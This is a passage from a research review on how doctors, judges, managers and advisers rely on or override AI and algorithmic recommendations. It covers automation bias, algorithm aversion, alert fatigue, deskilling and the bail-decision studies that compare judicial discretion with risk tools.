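Other readers change their minds because they trust the AI more than themselves. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiology residents why they had revised their first rating after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the category, roughly equal numbers said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, said they trusted it more than their own judgement, or gave other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was greater trust in the AI. Of these reasons, only having overlooked something involves looking at the image again. However,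 people's accounts of their own reasons are not very reliable.

### Omissions and reduced search

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested errors of omission with a commercial AI and ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 cases without the AI and then again with it six weeks later. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers detected a median of 71% of these cancers without the AI and 39% with it.

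The AI also wrongly flagged 14 women who had no cancer, but this did no apparent harm, as readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the AI and 21% without it. The round with AI always came second, so both changes could also have come from readers becoming less willing to call anything suspicious. However, Sánchez reports that gaze behaviour changed only when the AI's prompts were wrong, which a general shift between rounds would not explain. But the changes in gaze were tiny. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations a second with the AI and 0.47 without it.

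Shorter reading times are a clearer sign of reduced search. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), AI support cut the mean time per examination from 21 seconds to 13. Sensitivity fell by 7% and specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, rose by 28%. These results fit an earlier argument by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, based on aviation research, that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information. Searching less is not necessarily a mistake, since a good system makes some searching unnecessary.

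Test sets full of AI errors can make AI look worse than it is in use. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) used 150 mammography examinations, half of them with cancer, and found that readers were better at telling which had cancer when they used an AI. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez describes, randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading. If the AI had led readers to miss many cancers, more cancers should have surfaced between screening rounds. The rate of such cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so any misses the AI caused were too few to raise the total.

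### Advice that is hard to check

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify. A radiologist needs only seconds to check a spot an AI has marked on a scan, but a written diagnosis from a large language model takes much longer to check because the doctor has to reason through the case again. Explanations of the AI's output are meant to make checking easier, but the results are mixed.

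Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested how doctors respond to erroneous advice of this kind in a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. According to Sánchez, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. One group was offered the suggestions unaltered. For the other group, the researchers put clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. Under the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, assessors graded the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The physicians who were offered the erroneous suggestions reasoned less accurately.

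All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so the course did not fully protect them from accepting wrong recommendations. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. The trial also had no group working without the model, so some of the difference between the two groups may be the benefit that the other group got from correct suggestions.

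### Whether the AI label matters

People follow wrong advice from other people too. Susanne Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount. This suggests that the problem is how clinicians take advice under uncertainty, whatever its source.

A newer experiment finds that the label can matter, but only when the recommended score is too harsh. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), education experts reviewed identical student work alongside a deliberately wrong score. The researchers randomly varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient, and whether it was labelled as coming from a human or an AI. They then measured how far each expert's corrected mark was from an objective rating. When the score was too harsh,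 this distance was 22% larger under the AI label. For example, if experts who saw the human label ended up 10 points too low, those who saw the AI label would have ended up about 12 points too low. When the score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

A general tendency to defer to machines should have appeared in both cases. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect to the experts' belief that an AI giving a harsh score was more capable and more responsible for the score. The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because the researchers assigned the labels at random but could only measure the beliefs.

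### Learning from outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether experts stop following a bad system once they see the results. The participants were 223 physicians recruited online, 105 in a first experiment and 118 in a second. Each physician saw 60 fictional patients with a fictional disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

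In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of their label, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Label | Share given the drug | Mean rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Experiment 1 | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
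| Experiment 2 | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Experiment 2 | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and kept believing them. Their treatment choices also produced evidence that seemed to confirm the labels. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 "less sensitive" ones, only because more of the first group got the drug. At those rates, a physician would also leave only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients did without the drug. It was therefore reasonable to be somewhat uncertain about the labels.

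The physicians' mistake is harder to excuse in the second experiment. Roughly 25 of the 60 patients went untreated and most of them recovered, yet the physicians thought the drug worked. Their ratings for the "highly sensitive" group were close to 70 in both experiments, matching the percentage of treated patients who recovered. The physicians may have based their ratings on how many patients recovered after treatment, without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway.

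An earlier study by Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in the general public, so medical training gave no obvious protection. But the disease was invented, so the physicians had no knowledge of their own to check the labels against, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. The physician study also had no comparison group that received labels from a human source or no labels. The results therefore show how hard it is to unlearn a wrong classification, but this difficulty may not be specific to AI.

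In ordinary work the feedback is much worse. A radiologist who clears a mammogram may learn of a missed cancer a year or two later, or never. A judge who detains a defendant cannot find out what the defendant would have done if released. Experts who do learn outcomes see them one case at a time, and each outcome has many possible causes. If the system is usually right, its errors are also scattered among many correct recommendations. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. As Sánchez recounts, a check of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians had been using it without recognising how poorly it performed.

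### Dermatologists who kept their own view

Some experts are less easily swayed by wrong recommendations. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists, with 15 years' experience on average, to rate 24 photographs of skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). The dermatologists gave a rating, saw the AI's, and could then revise their own. They knew the AI was right about 80% of the time, and the researchers had made it wrong on five images.

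When dermatologists were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%. Following the AI every time would have raised it to 79%, because the advice they refused was right more often than wrong.

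The scoring largely explains why the share of correct answers lost to wrong advice (14%) was higher than the share of errors corrected by right advice (10%). Answers between 41 and 60 counted as wrong. Suppose a dermatologist first rated a malignant lesion 30 and the AI rated it 80. The dermatologist would have to move 62% of the way to the AI's rating to count as correct. If the dermatologist had started at 70 and the AI had wrongly rated the lesion 20, moving 20% of the way would have been enough to lose the correct answer. The average weight of advice, which does not depend on these cut-offs, was about 0.1 for both kinds of advice and slightly higher when the AI was right.

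The first answers that Küper and colleagues recorded also show that it can be misleading to compare cases an AI gets right with cases it gets wrong, as the mammography experiment did. Before seeing any advice, the dermatologists were right in 67% of the cases that the AI would get right and 51% of those it would get wrong, because the second set of images was harder. After the advice, the figures were 70% and 44%, so well over half of the final gap existed before the dermatologists saw the advice. In the mammography experiment, the gap was nearly 60 points for the two less experienced groups. That is probably too large to be explained by harder images alone, but without first answers nobody can tell how much of it the suggestions caused.

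Several differences may explain why the dermatologists resisted wrong recommendations better than the radiologists. The dermatologists had committed themselves to an answer before seeing the AI's, and they knew its error rate, whereas the radiologists had just seen it get ten out of ten right. Neighbouring BI-RADS categories are also so similar that a suggestion can easily move a reader from one to the next, while benign and malignant are further apart. The dermatologists were judging a familiar kind of image within their own specialism and could compare the AI's rating with it at once, but the physicians in the drug experiments could check the labels only by keeping track of 60 outcomes.

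No study has varied these features one at a time. The clinicians in the Seoul ear study shared several of them, but mostly accepted recommendations that contradicted their first diagnosis. This may be because their AI was more accurate and they had made that diagnosis months earlier.

### Reported trust and actual acceptance

Reported trust and reliance were poorly matched in these experiments too. Among the dermatologists, reported trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in how far they moved towards the AI. In the first drug experiment, neither the physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their rating of this AI's reliability significantly affected how they treated patients.

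The mismatch between trust and acceptance is clearest in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), a pilot study with 59 nurses and 9 physicians. Each participant accepted or rejected 21 AI recommendations, 11 of them wrong, and learned after every case whether the AI had been right. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted 374 of the 748 wrong ones (50%). They rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones (16%).

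Trust can fall without changing the decision because trust varies by degree, while an expert can only accept or reject a recommendation. A nurse whose trust falls from 5 to 4 may have noticed that something is wrong but still have enough trust to accept. The figures are rough because Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing answers as rejections, and nobody independently verified the participants' professional credentials.

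### Loss of skill through use

Experts rely on their own judgement to catch wrong recommendations, and regular use of AI might weaken that judgement. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without such software at four Polish centres, during the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. They compared the adenoma detection rate in the two periods, which is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

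Sánchez reports that the 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period.

van Zyl calls this "the first real-world documentation of AI-induced deskilling in clinical practice", which claims more than the design can support. Budzyń and colleagues did not randomise anything and had no comparison centres without the software, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed. Sánchez mentions differences in the patients, seasonal variation and trends already under way. Statistical adjustment can deal only with the differences that someone recorded. The study also covers a single country and a short period, and Sánchez's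 search found no other direct evidence of skill loss.

Even if the software did cause the decline, the endoscopists may have kept their skill but grown used to a prompt and watched the screen less carefully without it. Their detection rate could then recover soon after they stopped using the software, whereas a loss of skill would take retraining to repair. Researchers cannot tell which happened from three months of data. A better test would introduce the software at different centres on different dates, in random order, and follow the same doctors' unassisted detection rates for a year or more.

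## Why experts override recommendations, and whether overriding helps

Experts can catch a system's errors only if they are free to override it, but the same freedom lets them reject recommendations that are right. The override rate is hard to interpret by itself, because experts override for several reasons. They may know a relevant fact that the system lacks, or want a different balance between false positives and false negatives. They may have stopped trusting the system after seeing it make a mistake, or stopped reading its alerts because there are too many. Some experts, including radiologists, also ignore results that come without an explanation.

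### Private information and different aims

Private information, meaning facts that an algorithm cannot observe, is the strongest reason to override, but it is hard to distinguish from noise. *Man and Machine*, a review of risk tools in criminal courts (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), counts a gang tattoo or an expression of remorse as private information, and a defendant's manner or the judge's tiredness as noise. A judge who detains a defendant for seeming evasive will regard the evasiveness as private information, and may be right. Only the outcomes of many cases can show whether evasive defendants offend more often.

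An expert with different aims may override a recommendation without disputing the prediction behind it, like the judge who would set a different threshold for detention. Aims can also shift with circumstances. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The judges had probably learned nothing new about the defendants, but an unpopular release had become riskier for the judges. Recommendations can also change that risk by protecting judges from blame, which is one possible explanation for the effects on bail decisions that Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

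### Distrust after an error

The people who preferred an algorithm's advice in the experiments by Logg and colleagues had not seen it fail. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested what happens when people see an algorithm fail. In the first of their five studies, 361 people played admissions officers and used application data to forecast how well real business students had done, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Before the main task, one group made 15 forecasts and saw how both they and the model had done. Another saw only its own results, a third saw only the model's, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for ten more students would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. The bonus was a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual result.

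Most participants who had no information about the model's performance chose it over the human forecaster. Those who had seen its results were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake. Some loss of confidence is reasonable if the model does worse than expected, but many participants who had seen both forecasters' results chose the worse one.

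Participants in all five studies were university laboratory participants or online workers who had to choose a single forecaster to use for all cases, whereas a doctor or judge can usually override one recommendation and accept the next. There is less evidence on professionals. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Hal Arkes and others in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on algorithmic forecasts and did worse as a result.

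The same team later found that people are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can adjust it. In the first study of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) told 288 participants that a model's forecasts of students' test scores were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using their own. Others, if they chose the model, could move each of its 20 forecasts by up to 10 percentiles or replace 10 of them. Participants chose the model much more often when they could change its forecasts, which made their own forecasts more accurate.

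A second study found that the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, which suggests that people wanted some control rather than a lot. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that adjustments often make algorithmic forecasts worse, but limiting their size also limits the error they can add. For example, someone whose own forecasts miss by 25 percentiles would still gain by using the model, even if their adjustments raised its average error from 17.5 to 22.5. An employer who requires staff to use a model has less to gain from allowing adjustments, because the benefit came from people who would otherwise have refused to use it.

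### Too many alerts

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) describes two ways in which decision-makers might become less responsive to a system's recommendations. In its "low trust" model, a person becomes less likely to follow a recommendation as they see more errors. In its "capacity constraint" model, they become less likely to do so as they receive more high-risk warnings, whether or not the warnings are correct, because people can act on only so many. Both models are assumptions about behaviour rather than measurements. Under the first, making the system more accurate would restore trust, while the second implies that the system should issue fewer warnings.

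Both problems can occur together. Raji and Liu cite a finding that even a few bad sepsis predictions can cause alert fatigue in clinicians. A clinician who investigated every alert from the Epic Sepsis Model would have found a real case only about one time in eight.

The longest record of experts overriding recommendations comes from prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses, mostly by applying fixed rules. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such warnings. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that doctors treating outpatients overrode 53% of 157,483 warnings. Reviewers judged about 53% of those overrides appropriate, so roughly a quarter of all the warnings were overridden inappropriately. They considered 92% of overrides appropriate for allergy warnings, but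 only 12% for warnings about patients' kidney function.

The gap between those two figures shows why a high override rate does not prove carelessness. A doctor is right to dismiss an allergy warning about a drug that the patient has since taken safely. But dismissing dozens of such warnings can become a habit, and the doctor may then dismiss the kidney warning too.

### Missing outcomes

Nanji and colleagues had reviewers judge whether each override was sound. Judging overrides by their results is harder, because the decision often determines which results anyone can see. No one sees how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, how a rejected applicant would have done if accepted, or how a treated patient would have fared without treatment.

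Some mistaken overrides are much more visible than others. Suppose a judge overrides 20 recommendations, releasing ten defendants whom the algorithm would have detained and detaining ten whom it would have released. If three of the released defendants commit a crime, the court's records will show three apparent mistakes, but they will show none among the ten detentions, even if all ten detained defendants would have committed no crime if released.

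Looking only at the defendants who were released could make the algorithm seem safer than it is. They may have been safer than detained defendants with the same score, because judges saw something reassuring in their files. Considering every possible outcome for the detained defendants doesn't help much either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared bail judges with an algorithm in a large American city. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0%, if all the detained defendants would have misbehaved when released, to 98%, if none would have.

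### How to compare judges with an algorithm

The city's judges decide whether a defendant should stay in jail before trial. The law allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. Each judge receives a report with two risk scores, a recommendation and details that the algorithm does not use, such as a description of the charges. Angelova and colleagues analysed 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, which together made up 18% of all recommendations.

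The researchers relied on the court's rota, which assigns cases to judges almost at random within a given shift and period. Each judge therefore faces a similar mix of defendants, so differences in their results reflect their decisions. The near-random assignment also helps fill in the missing outcomes.

The researchers estimated how many defendants would commit misconduct if the algorithm released everyone with a score below a given cut-off. Suppose one judge releases 80% of this group and 12% of those released commit misconduct, while another releases 90% and the figure is 13%. A straight line through these points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimated misconduct rate for the whole group. The researchers drew this line through the results of all 62 judges. Many of them released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line did not have to extend far beyond the data.

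They then repeated the extrapolation for a range of cut-offs, which gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at release rates from just under 70% to 100%. Finally, they compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Both misconduct rates are shares of the defendants released. Comparing the judge with the algorithm at the same release rate separates her accuracy from her aims. A strict judge might have a low misconduct rate only because she releases fewer people, but the algorithm's rate would also fall if it released fewer. If she ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but releases more or fewer of them, the effect is zero. It is positive if her ranking is less accurate than the algorithm's and negative if it is more accurate.

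### What the bail study found

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random.

The comparison with chance is the least certain of these results. The 69% has a standard error of 14 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 97%. It also depends heavily on one extrapolated number, the misconduct rate if everyone were released. This rate is 14.7% under the main method, with a standard error of one point, and 13.5% under a more flexible version. The actual rate among released defendants was 15.9%. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more certain. At least 87% still did worse under a version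 of the analysis with extrapolation only as far as the most lenient judge and best-case assumptions for the judges after that.

The algorithm was only moderately good. If it released just over 80% of defendants, an estimated 13.8% would commit misconduct, compared with 14.7% if defendants were released by lottery. About half of the judges' shortfall therefore came from the algorithm's advantage over chance, and the rest from the judges doing worse than chance. They did worse because they detained some fairly safe defendants while releasing riskier ones.

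Angelova and colleagues also point out that the misconduct rate would fall if the judges released everyone. The number of incidents, however, would rise. The judges now release 83 of every 100 defendants, and about 13 commit misconduct. If they released all 100, about 15 would. Whether releasing everyone is worthwhile depends on how one weighs two more incidents against 17 fewer people in jail.

In the peer-reviewed version in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) again report that 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it, that most make overrides that are no better than random, and that 10% do better. The more exact figures of 2.4 points and 69% come from the 2023 working paper.

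### What the better judges use

Angelova and colleagues divided judges into a better and a worse group to study how they differ. The better group contained every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This group is therefore broader than the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm, and some of its members probably did not beat it. As a group, however, their misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the other judges' rate was 3.5 points above it.

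The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar risk scores. They also gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm used, such as a defendant's age and criminal record. To find out what set the groups apart, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, while the worse judges did worse than theirs. When they departed from their usual habits, the better judges seem to have been using helpful private information, while the other judges' departures seem to have been random variation that made their decisions worse.

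Some of the noise came from how judges responded to information in the reports. The worse judges were less likely to release defendants who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither fact predicted much misconduct. They were more likely than the better judges to release defendants whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, even though these did predict misconduct. They also reacted to unrelated cases. After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, the worse judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate did not change significantly.

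In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances when setting bail, while the worse judges said they gave more to demographic factors such as race. Their decisions partly matched these answers. At the same risk score, the better judges were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to impose conditions about drugs and alcohol, while the worse judges were 10 points more likely to demand money.

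These differences allow another explanation of why the better judges did well. Supervision or treatment may stop a defendant from reoffending, so a judge who orders it could have a lower misconduct rate without being better at predicting who is dangerous. Effective supervision and better prediction both count as success in the study, but only better prediction would justify letting a judge override the algorithm's recommendation about whom to release. A court could follow that recommendation and still let the judge set the conditions of release.

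Judges' years of experience, political affiliation and whether they had a law degree did not predict their performance. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but with 62 judges and several characteristics tested, this could easily be a chance result.

### A trial in which the judge did better

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict the bail study. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used formula based on age and criminal history. The judge chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which releases a defendant without a deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found that the judge went against the tool's recommendation in slightly over 30% of cases. Showing the judge the recommendation increased agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did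 not make the decisions more accurate. Following the tool in every case would have made the decisions worse, mainly by imposing cash bail on more people who would not have offended if released on a signature bond. Replacing the judge with a large language model would also have made the decisions worse.

The trial handled missing outcomes differently. The researchers showed the judge the recommendation in a random subset of cases, so the cases with and without it should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases, and in each the judge gives signature bonds to 600 people who behave well. Nobody knows how many others would have behaved well but had to post cash bail. That number must be the same in both groups, though, so the recommendation has not changed how often the judge imposes cash bail unnecessarily. This way, the researchers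 can measure how the tool changes the judge's error rate without knowing the rate itself. Their comparison of the judge with the tool alone is less exact. The tool would give signature bonds to some people whom the judge required to post cash bail, so the researchers can only place its errors within a range.

Where the Wisconsin judge and the tool disagreed, the tool was usually harsher, so following it would have meant imposing cash bail more often. The judge may have done better by choosing a more sensible cut-off, without ranking defendants any better than the tool. Angelova and colleagues removed this possibility from their study by comparing at equal release rates. Judges with the same skill could therefore do worse than the algorithm in that study but better than the tool in Wisconsin. The Wisconsin result is a good argument against obeying that tool's recommendations, but a county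 could also respond by changing the cut-off.

As Raji and Liu point out, the trial was also limited to one judge, who saw the score only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat defendants consistently might ignore a score that is available in only half the cases, but use it if it appeared in every file. So although showing the score had only a small effect in the trial, it may have a larger one in normal use.

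Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find the same pattern of frequent overrides and small effects across the research on criminal courts. They conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that there is little evidence on when overrides improve those decisions.

### Hiring, retail and college advising

Evidence from hiring resembles that from the bail study. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. Managers overrode the test when, for example, they hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who overrode the test more often hired workers who left sooner. If they had been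 using private information well, their hires should have stayed longer.

This study also has missing outcomes, because nobody knows how long the rejected green applicants would have stayed. Hoffman and colleagues therefore compared managers with each other rather than comparing each hire with the applicant who was passed over. Length of employment is also only one measure of a good hire. A manager might reasonably prefer an excellent worker who leaves after a year to a mediocre one who stays for two.

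Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020) made a more controlled comparison in a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where software proposed which products to stock and merchants could override it. The overrides reduced profits by about 6% on average, but they increased profits on products at the growth stage of their life cycle and reduced them on mature ones. This fits the theory well, because software can analyse a mature product's long sales record better than a merchant can, whereas a newer product has little history and the merchant may know why customers have started to want it.

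College advisers also seem to have useful private information. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) examined a randomised trial of an advising programme in which an algorithm flagged students at risk of dropping out. Advisers decided whom to contact and what to do. The study estimates that advisers plausibly used information the algorithm lacked to target about two in three of their interventions. Their notes mentioned students' finances and personal circumstances, which the advisers often learned about by talking to the students. The bail judges had far less opportunity to learn anything new. They usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes.

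The advising study is weaker evidence that discretion improves outcomes, because it tested whether advisers used extra information rather than whether students would have done worse if the algorithm had chosen the interventions.

Evidence from medicine is mixed on whether overriding guidelines helps. Angelova and colleagues cite Jason Abaluck and others (2021), who found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation. They also cite Amy Finkelstein and others (2022), who found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they knew more about when the guidelines did not apply.

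### A test for private information

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Rohan Alur and colleagues (2023) propose a test of whether experts know anything that an algorithm could not learn from its data. The test compares pairs of cases whose recorded data are identical or nearly so. Suppose two patients have the same age, symptoms and test results, but a doctor admits one to hospital and sends the other home. If the doctor has no further information, the admitted patient is no more likely than the other to have needed care.

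The test checks whether the expert's decisions still help to predict the outcome once the recorded data are taken into account. The researchers calculate the expert's errors, then repeatedly swap the expert's decisions at random within pairs and recalculate the errors each time. If the real decisions produce fewer errors than almost all of the swapped ones, the expert must be using information outside the data.

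If a doctor with no extra information admits one patient from each of 20 pairs, and exactly one patient in each pair turns out to need care, the doctor has a 50% chance of choosing correctly in each pair. The chance of choosing correctly in 16 or more pairs is about 0.6%, so a doctor who did so would almost certainly have private information. Choosing correctly in 11 pairs would not show that a doctor had private information, because chance alone produces a result at least that good about 41% of the time.

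The researchers applied the test to emergency doctors treating patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel, and found that the doctors used information missing from a standard risk score. The score was still arguably more accurate than the doctors. Both can be true because the test does not measure how well doctors use the recorded data. A doctor may notice that a patient looks very unwell, which the score cannot capture, but also give too much weight to an unimportant blood test. That doctor would pass the test by using the extra information, but could still be less accurate than the score overall.

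If an expert passes the test, their judgement could improve the algorithm's predictions if someone combined the two properly, but the expert's own overrides may not improve them. The test also depends on close matches. If two matched patients differ slightly in age and the doctor is responding to that difference, the doctor may appear to have information the algorithm lacks, even though the algorithm also has their ages. With detailed records, there may be few close matches to compare.

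### Whether to forbid overrides

If most judges' overrides do harm, a court might do best to forbid them. The bail study provides fairly strong evidence for this in the city it examined. Replacing the judges' decisions with the algorithm's at the same release rates would reduce the misconduct rate there by 2.4 points.

A court would gain little by letting the better judges keep their discretion and restricting only the rest. The averages for the two groups imply that the worse judges heard nearly four-fifths of the cases. Restricting only them would reduce misconduct by about 2.7 points, compared with 2.4 for restricting everyone. This 0.3-point difference is probably an overestimate, because the same data were used both to identify the better judges and to measure their performance. Past performance is informative, with a correlation of 0.64 between the two halves of the period after adjustment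 for statistical noise. But the estimates for individual judges are imprecise, so a court would restrict some of the wrong judges.

A more serious objection is that experts who do worse on the measured outcome may have been pursuing a different one. Angelova and colleagues tested several versions of this objection. To allow for judges who cared more about violent crime than missed court dates, they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. They also considered whether judges accepted more misconduct in return for treating racial groups more equally. About a third of judges did produce smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, but more accurate judges also tended to be fairer. When the researchers analysed defendants separately by race, age, education and seriousness of charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the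 algorithm in each group.

These checks cover only what the researchers could measure. A judge may release a father because his children would otherwise go into care, and accept a somewhat higher risk of a missed court date. The law in this city forbids that reasoning, so it is fair to count the result against the judge. In sentencing, however, judges may legitimately consider deterrence and retribution as well as the risk of reoffending, so departing from a tool that predicts only reoffending is not necessarily a mistake. In medicine, a patient's wishes can justify a treatment that is worse by the measured outcome.

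A ban on overrides would impose the tool's cut-off as well as its ranking. The bail study held each judge's release rate fixed, so it does not show what would happen if judges had to follow every recommendation. In that city the difference might be small on average, because the algorithm recommends release in about 84% of cases and judges grant it in 83%. In Dane County, the judge would have had to impose cash bail more often, with worse results. A court that wants to use an algorithm's ranking should therefore choose the cut-off separately.

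Overrides also produce the evidence needed to check the algorithm. If every judge detained every defendant with the highest risk score, nobody would learn how such defendants behave when released, and the score could become outdated without anyone noticing. The estimates in the bail study were possible only because judges disagreed with the algorithm and with each other. A court that forbade overrides would need another way to get this evidence, such as releasing a small random share of defendants near the cut-off.

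For cases like Meehl's professor with the broken leg, an organisation can take a middle course by allowing overrides only for reasons the algorithm does not already take into account, and requiring the expert to record the reason at the time. The pretrial officers who prepare the reports in the bail study work under a similar rule. They may recommend an override only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They do so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. That imbalance is a reason to check their overrides too, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant could have been safely released.

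## What experts do when a system gives no reasons

A doctor who disagrees with a colleague can ask for reasons, and may find that one of them has overlooked something, but many AI systems give no reasons. Some experts follow them anyway. The clinicians in the Seoul ear study saw only the AI's diagnosis, yet accepted most of the recommendations that contradicted their own first view. Other experts ignore nearly everything a system produces without an explanation. Researchers have observed both responses in a single hospital, which helps to show how far the lack of reasons explains each one.

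### Kinds of opacity

Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company or government may keep a system's workings secret. A user may lack the technical knowledge to understand workings that are public. Or the model may be so complex that not even its designers can follow how it turned the data into a result. Disclosure can end secrecy and training can supply missing knowledge, but neither does much about complexity. As Blackman and Veerapen (2025) point out, even the most complex algorithm can technically be described in full. But the description would be too long and involved for a radiologist to learn from it why the software marked one spot on a scan.

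An expert may not know how developers built and tested a tool, or may not know why it gave a particular result. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) separate these two problems in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* and call the second "opacity". A radiologist may have read about a tool's training images and error rates but be unable to tell why it marked a particular spot. Conversely, anyone using Burgess's 1928 parole score could see which of the 21 factors had counted against a prisoner, but might not have known how well the score worked outside Illinois. Knowing how a tool was tested helps an expert decide how far to rely on it in general, while knowing the reason for a result helps them judge whether that result is a mistake.

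### Three departments in one hospital

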